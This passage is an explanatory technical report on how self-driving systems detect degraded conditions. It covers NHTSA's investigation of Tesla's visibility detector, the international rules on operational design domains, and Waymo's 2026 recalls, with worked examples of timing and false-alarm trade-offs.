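| Fréchet distance, energy and LanePerf | The relation fitted at home between the inputs to the estimator and F1 still holds |
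| Monte Carlo dropout | Wrong answers vary more than right ones when units are switched off |

Covariate shift, the assumption that the right answer for any given image stays the same, is not enough to estimate the error rate. It rules out swapped labels for images like those in training, but a daytime training set contains no labels for very dark images, so the estimator still has to extrapolate.

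A small labelled sample from the new domain gives direct evidence of the error rate, and Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend collecting one when the shift may be severe. If a classifier is 80% accurate, checking 100 independent answers estimates its accuracy with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or four percentage points. To be independent, the answers would have to come from separate drives, not neighbouring frames. A manufacturer can collect such a sample before selling a car in a new country, but the car cannot collect one when it has just driven into fog.

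## Tesla's visibility detector under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and needs human supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from its cars. It also added what it calls a degradation detection system, through a software update to new and existing cars. The system is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether it does.

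The case shows the harm that a missed or late warning can cause on a real road. NHTSA's public documents do not describe how the detector works, so the case does not test DM, SelfOracle or any other published method.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended removing radar by writing on Twitter that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as Jalopnik reported in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He was arguing that radar made perception worse overall. That may be true in clear air, but radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, so radar might detect a vehicle that the cameras miss. Without radar, a car also can't check its cameras against a second kind of sensor.

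### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) estimated that the inquiry covered 2.4 million cars. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

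On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then the agency had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents. The death count remained at one. An engineering analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

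In 2024, the alleged problem was that the car failed to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also made the allegation more specific, saying that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. No camera can see through thick dust, but a car may still be able to detect the dust and warn the driver.

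In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system also gave a late alert or none. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These crashes show that the detector can fail, but not how often. NHTSA was looking for crashes, so its sample leaves out every drive on which the detector gave a timely warning, or missed fog but no crash followed. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how often FSD was used in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly FSD mileage, but those figures would not show how many miles were driven in fog or glare.

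### Crashes that Tesla's records may miss

The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it studied. A company searching millions of drives for crashes in fog needs some record of which drives were foggy. If that record came partly from the detector, the crashes in which the detector failed would be the hardest to find.

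In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash included poor visibility that the car had detected or a consumer had alleged. In July 2026 the agency explicitly added poor visibility identified in a later assessment, which covers crashes where the detector missed the poor visibility and nobody complained.

Both definitions largely exclude ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that a car can handle them with its wipers and headlights. The investigation is therefore narrower than most research on domain shift, where night is often among the hardest conditions.

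A separate audit concerns how promptly Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

### Whether the update would have helped

Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

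Tesla's conclusion that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes is weak evidence that it works. Affecting a crash could mean preventing it, or only giving an earlier alert that still came too late. NHTSA also says Tesla made updates in response to known crashes. If some of the nine guided the design, the update would probably do better on them than on new crashes. Even so, Tesla did not conclude that it might have affected the other six.

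In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original detector and the updated one.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to specify

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concerns one company's product, but several of the questions would make a good specification for any monitor. Request 7 asks Tesla to describe:

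- conditions that may reduce FSD's ability to detect and project a path
- conditions that FSD recognises while remaining engaged
- conditions that FSD recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver
- conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

The last item is the hardest to answer because engineers can list conditions in which the detector failed their tests, but not conditions that nobody thought to test.

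NHTSA also wants four time intervals for conditions that lead to a handover: from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If the response depends on how severe the condition is, Tesla has to give the intervals for each level. A single average could obscure a slow response to light dust if the response to thick fog is fast.

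Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, when a cloud of dust comes into view. A lorry has stopped inside the cloud, 150 metres ahead. The detector takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another half second to alert the driver, who brakes 2.5 seconds after the alert.

| Event | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Dust comes into view | 0 s | 0 m |
| Detector recognises it | 2.0 s | 50 m |
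| Driver receives an alert | 2.5 s | 62.5 m |
| Driver brakes | 5.0 s | 125 m |

If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres a second every second, it needs another 25²/(2 × 6) = 52 metres to stop, or 177 metres in all. It therefore hits the lorry. With only 25 metres left for braking, its speed at impact is

$$\sqrt{25^2 - 2\times 6\times 25} \approx 18 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 65 km/h. Had the detector recognised the dust in half a second, the car would have stopped about 10 metres short of the lorry.

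An alert one second before impact would have made no difference, because the driver would not have reached the brake in time. Liang and colleagues' monitor gave 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning in simulation, which would also have been too short for this driver.

NHTSA also asks what the car does before it disengages, such as slowing down. Suppose that recognition in the example still takes two seconds, but the car then slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second. Its speed has fallen to 19 metres per second by the time the driver brakes, and it stops about 4 metres short of the lorry. Slowing automatically can therefore make up for some of the delay in recognising the dust, but a false alarm would slow the car for no reason.

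Request 8 is for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would help show whether a speed is safe. If a car in fog can detect a stopped lorry only from 60 metres away, it has less distance in which to stop than the car in the example travelled before its driver braked.

### Thresholds and missed warnings

NHTSA names two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". In Request 15, it asks for each version's classification threshold and numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. It also asks how many training, validation and test examples represent fog, glare or airborne dust.

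All four counts matter because poor visibility is rare. Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 stretches of road, of which 100 have poor visibility. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. A more useful one might catch 90 of the 100 bad stretches but wrongly flag 198 (2%) of the other 9,900, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct. Raising its threshold might cut the false alarms to 20 and make 75% of alarms correct, but it would then catch only 60 bad stretches. Without a count of missed stretches, the higher threshold could look like a clear improvement.

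NHTSA is looking for this kind of trade-off. Request 16 covers changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused. For each change, Tesla must describe any effect on the share of real poor-visibility cases the system detects.

NHTSA's questions about training data suggest that it understands the detector to be a classifier trained on labelled examples of particular conditions. If so, the detector differs from most monitors built on reconstruction or feature density, which learn only what familiar input looks like. A classifier can learn to distinguish a blurred patch caused by harmless dirt from a similar one caused by dangerous dust, but it may miss conditions that its labels do not cover. NHTSA has separately asked for the algorithm.

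Even a correct detection helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could hear the old alert but might not see the new one. Fewer chimes might make drivers less likely to ignore the ones that remain, but Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise when they need to intervene and to respond. It has also asked what confidence threshold triggers each alert, how large and loud the alert is, and whether the driver can dismiss it.

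### Photon counting and the driver's duty

Tesla says it has improved both the detector and what the cameras can see. In April 2025, it told investors that it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera-based system. It gave NHTSA a presentation on the subject that July. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla says the presentation includes data captured in low visibility using photon counting, but asks NHTSA to keep it confidential.

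The claim is plausible for some glare, because measurements taken closer to the sensor may preserve differences that ordinary image processing discards when it turns a very bright area uniformly white. But the public claim concerns glare, whereas dust or fog can block light before it reaches the camera. Better processing could bring out a faint outline but could not recover the blocked light. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection and the system's response.

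Changing the camera's processing could also affect the visibility detector, because images of the same fog may then look different from those it trained on. Changing the camera poses the same problem, and that alone miscalibrated several published monitors. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the detector's triggers or thresholds because of photon counting.

Tesla's other main defence is that the driver is responsible. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that Tesla describes FSD as requiring drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. A footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD does not make the car autonomous. This argument is partly convincing in fog, because an attentive driver can see fog without an alert.

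That argument is weaker when the driver and the camera see different things. A sun visor may let the driver see the road clearly while glare blinds a camera behind the windscreen. Even in fog, the driver can't tell from the view outside whether FSD has detected the vehicle ahead. In its 2024 request, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing when conditions were suitable for the system, so it was concerned with whether the car gave them enough information to decide.

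Tesla's public statements could make the driver's job harder. Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA lists 15 such examples and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Electrek (2026) thinks NHTSA is building a record of the gap between how Tesla markets FSD and what it can do.

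### What is public and where the case stands

Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. The agency has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind the document. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded, though it may suggest that radar helped in some situations.

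Much of the technical evidence is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold its explanation of how FSD works in poor visibility, arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own systems. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. In a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled in 2026 that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions are confidential. But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown releasing data on operational design domains would cause harm, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

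As a result, outside researchers can't check the most important timings. NHTSA has asked since 2024 for the interval between the last visibility alert and each crash, but its public findings give the timing only as "immediately before". That could mean half a second or two seconds, and some drivers could brake with two seconds' warning but not with half a second.

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. At the company's request, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the answers on individual crashes, photon counting, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on recognisable conditions, time intervals, error counts and the detection algorithm were still due in August. As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open, and neither NHTSA nor Tesla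 had announced a recall from it.

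## Declared operating limits: the rules, and Waymo's recalls in 2026

Tesla relies on a driver to take over when its cameras have poor visibility. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator declares in advance the conditions under which it may drive, and the car has to stop or turn back when those conditions no longer hold. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. California's legal definition includes area, road type, speed, weather and time of day.

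Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, set out its Californian ODD in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The ODD covers every type of road from freeways to parking lots, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main exclusions are roads with widespread snow or ice and anywhere outside an approved map. Waymo may tighten these limits at any time, for example around certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside the limits then in force, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over somewhere safe.

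### A list and a distance

A car is inside a declared ODD only if every condition on the list holds. For a simple list with type of road *r*, speed *v*, rainfall *w* and position *g*,

$$\text{inside the ODD}\iff r\in R,\quad v\le v_{\max},\quad w\le w_{\max},\quad g\in G$$

where *R* is the set of permitted road types and *G* the approved area. A density monitor like that of Keser and colleagues instead accepts an image if its log-density is above a threshold. The two tests can disagree:

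| Scene | Declared list | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway in daylight, like the training images | Inside | Familiar |
| The same motorway after a wildfire has blackened the verges | Inside | Unfamiliar |
| Ordinary street one block beyond the approved map | Outside | Familiar |
| Road under deep snow, for a system trained without snow | Outside | Unfamiliar |

The perception network would probably work as well on a street just beyond the map as it did a block earlier. But the operator may not have checked the local road rules or may lack a permit, and images can't show either problem.

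A list is easy to enforce because a regulator can establish whether a car was on a freeway. A dispute about whether its log-density was too low would be much harder to settle. However, a list that limits each condition separately permits every combination of the allowed conditions, so four types of road, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 48 permitted combinations. A company could have thousands of images for each item on the list but almost none of fog at dusk on a rural road. The list would still permit that drive, though a density score might flag it.

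The car also needs a way to check whether it is within each limit. A map and a clock are enough to check position and time of day. A limit such as "visibility of at least 100 metres" requires a detector that works in fog, and the Tesla investigation concerns a detector that allegedly didn't. Waymo's declaration avoids this problem by including all fog, so its cars must drive safely in any fog.

### What the three regulations require

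UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a driver remains available. UNECE is the UN body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h and to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control to the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough that the car could stop beforehand if the driver did nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include road construction, bad weather and an approaching emergency vehicle. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal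 risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

Regulation 157 also requires a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them. The system might refuse to switch on, slow down, or hand over control. At 60 km/h, the sensors must be able to see at least 46 metres ahead. At this speed a car travels 16.7 metres a second, so braking at 4 metres per second every second, which is ordinarily the limit in a minimal risk manoeuvre, takes

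$$\frac{16.7^2}{2\times 4}\approx 35\text{ metres}$$

This leaves 11 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to detect an obstacle and start braking. A later set of amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes and responses to emergency vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157*, 2022).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to take over. The manufacturer sets measurable limits for the ODD, including rain, fog, light and road type. The system must recognise these limits, anticipate leaving the ODD, and respond when a condition no longer holds. At the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any operator on board or at a remote station.

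The newest text is UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. A UNECE forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December. Under the treaty, countries have six months from the notice of 30 July to object, and objections from more than a fifth of them would block it (United Nations, 2026). It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

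Regulation 185 and a parallel UN technical regulation both rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of the parallel regulation as requiring manufacturers to define the ODD, monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences. A proposed revision to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes operation outside the ODD as a failure to meet the ODD's conditions. Whether a vehicle is outside its ODD therefore depends on the declared conditions, and an image that looks nothing like the training data could still come from inside the ODD.

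Neither Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation requires a statistical monitor. They also don't specify what share of boundary crossings a system must detect or how many false alarms it may raise. Published summaries of Regulation 185 mention no such requirement either. The EU's 2022 text gives an indicative safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but this applies to the whole system. A manufacturer could offer a monitor such as DM as evidence, and the approval authority would have to judge whether it was good enough.

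Leaving the method open makes sense while monitors are improving quickly. But no published monitor can meet a duty to recognise every relevant situation. Without a required detection rate, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

None of these texts governs Waymo's US service. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, NHTSA can seek recalls, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars.

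### Floods, closed ramps and cones

In January 2026, Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that it operated in 15 US cities by November. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars repeatedly meeting situations for which they had no set response. Waymo considers its technology highly transferable to new environments, but in its January letter it also promises thorough validation before driverless service begins in any new area.

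The freeway failures whose locations Waymo gave in its June filing happened around Phoenix and San Francisco, two of its oldest markets, so a change of city does not explain the failures well. The type of road was newer, since Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

Waymo's 2026 flood recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, began with an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed.

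As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The cars don't need to recognise floodwater on roads they avoid, but Waymo loses trips on roads that turn out to be dry, and the cars are still exposed to floods that it failed to predict.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events:

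- In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times without recognising the signs.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo attributes the second group to wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car failed to recognise the zone, its perception was at fault and a monitor might have had an error to detect. But a car that recognised the zone and gave more weight to another hazard may have had no perception error.

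Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more when a car entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

### The November restrictions

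The incidents continued after the update. Waymo counted eight involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. In one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

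Another Waymo tried to pass police conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. It said it was evaluating its performance and working with Californian officials to resume service, and stressed that the Route 101 incident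 had caused no injuries or collisions.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it develops a permanent remedy. The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. A car could stop as instructed but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo corrected this in software before it filed the recall.

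The hand-signal problem resembles one from the previous year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still extended.

These events show that the June remedy was insufficient, but not whether it helped. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, compared with 11 recorded incidents in 40 days in the autumn. Nobody outside the company can compare the rates without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

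Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which is strong evidence in its favour but of limited use for judging how its cars handle freeway closures. In January, Waymo described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, which exclude freeways. The closed-lane incidents also caused no crashes, so they wouldn't have worsened the crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. A car with an excellent crash record can therefore still enter places where road workers reasonably assume there is no traffic.

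### Unfamiliar appearance and unfamiliar meaning

An appearance-based monitor could have helped only if the scene looked unusual. The public filings and regulators' statements contain no mismatch scores or information about how unusual the images were, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Event | How the scene probably looked | Could an appearance-based monitor have flagged it? |
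|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Unusual, with water across the lane | Probably, but the car had already detected the water |
| Closed ramps | An ordinary ramp with a closure sign | Probably not |
| Coned-off freeway lanes | An ordinary freeway with cones | Possibly, if training included few freeway works |
| Police traffic break | A police car ahead on a freeway | Unlikely from one image, possibly from its motion |
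| Officer directing traffic | A person standing in a junction | Probably not |
| Stopped school bus | A school bus with its lights flashing | Probably not |

In every case except the flood, the difficulty was probably what familiar objects meant in combination. For example, a row of cones that protects workers when it stands beside a lane closes the lane when it stands across it. Moving the cones a few metres changes where the car may drive but hardly changes the image. In a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a cone 0.9 metres tall and 0.4 metres wide measures about 10.5 by 4.7 pixels from 60 metres away, which is about 50 pixels, or 0.01% of a 1,024 by 512 image. A score for the whole image would depend far more on the sky, the road surface and the surrounding traffic.

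Scores designed to detect semantic shift would not necessarily do better, because the objects were probably not new. A perception network for American roads very probably has classes for cones, police cars, people and school buses. It could label every object correctly while the planning software still failed to determine what they required the car to do.

Mistakes involving hand signals and school buses may also be hard to detect from a single image. The cars stopped at first, which suggests that they had recognised something requiring them to stop, but then moved off too soon. An image of the officer or the bus taken just before a car moved off might look almost identical to one taken while it was correctly waiting. The traffic break also developed over several seconds, so a monitor of unusual motion would have had a better chance of detecting it than one that scored single frames. But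 an unusual-motion score would not by itself show that the car should stay behind the police.

A sensitive appearance monitor might still have flagged some closures because freeway construction was rare in its training data, but it would probably have flagged many harmless roadworks as well. At January's rate of 450,000 trips a week, Waymo would have provided about 2.6 million trips in the 40 days that included the 11 recorded incidents. A monitor that wrongly flagged one trip in 1,000 would have raised about 2,600 false alarms to catch at most 11 incidents. Only some of those trips used freeways, but even if only one in ten did, there would have been about 260 false alarms.

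A more direct check would compare the car's planned path with what the perception network had detected. Software could refuse a path that crossed a line of cones, or require remote approval before the car passed a closed-ramp sign. This check wouldn't depend on whether the scene is unfamiliar, but the network would have to detect the cones or sign. It would also need exceptions, because road workers sometimes direct traffic through gaps in cones.

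Cars in the fleet could also warn each other. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area cars entered construction lanes on another. If several of those cars encountered the same closure, a report from the first could have kept the others away, even if they all misread the scene. The filing does not give the locations or times needed to tell how many entries this would have prevented.

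For now, California's restriction relies on the simplest item in the ODD, whether the road is a freeway. The car can use a map to identify a freeway before reaching it, without having to judge whether the cones look unusual or what they mean. But the restriction also prevents Waymo's passengers from taking freeway trips when all lanes are open.
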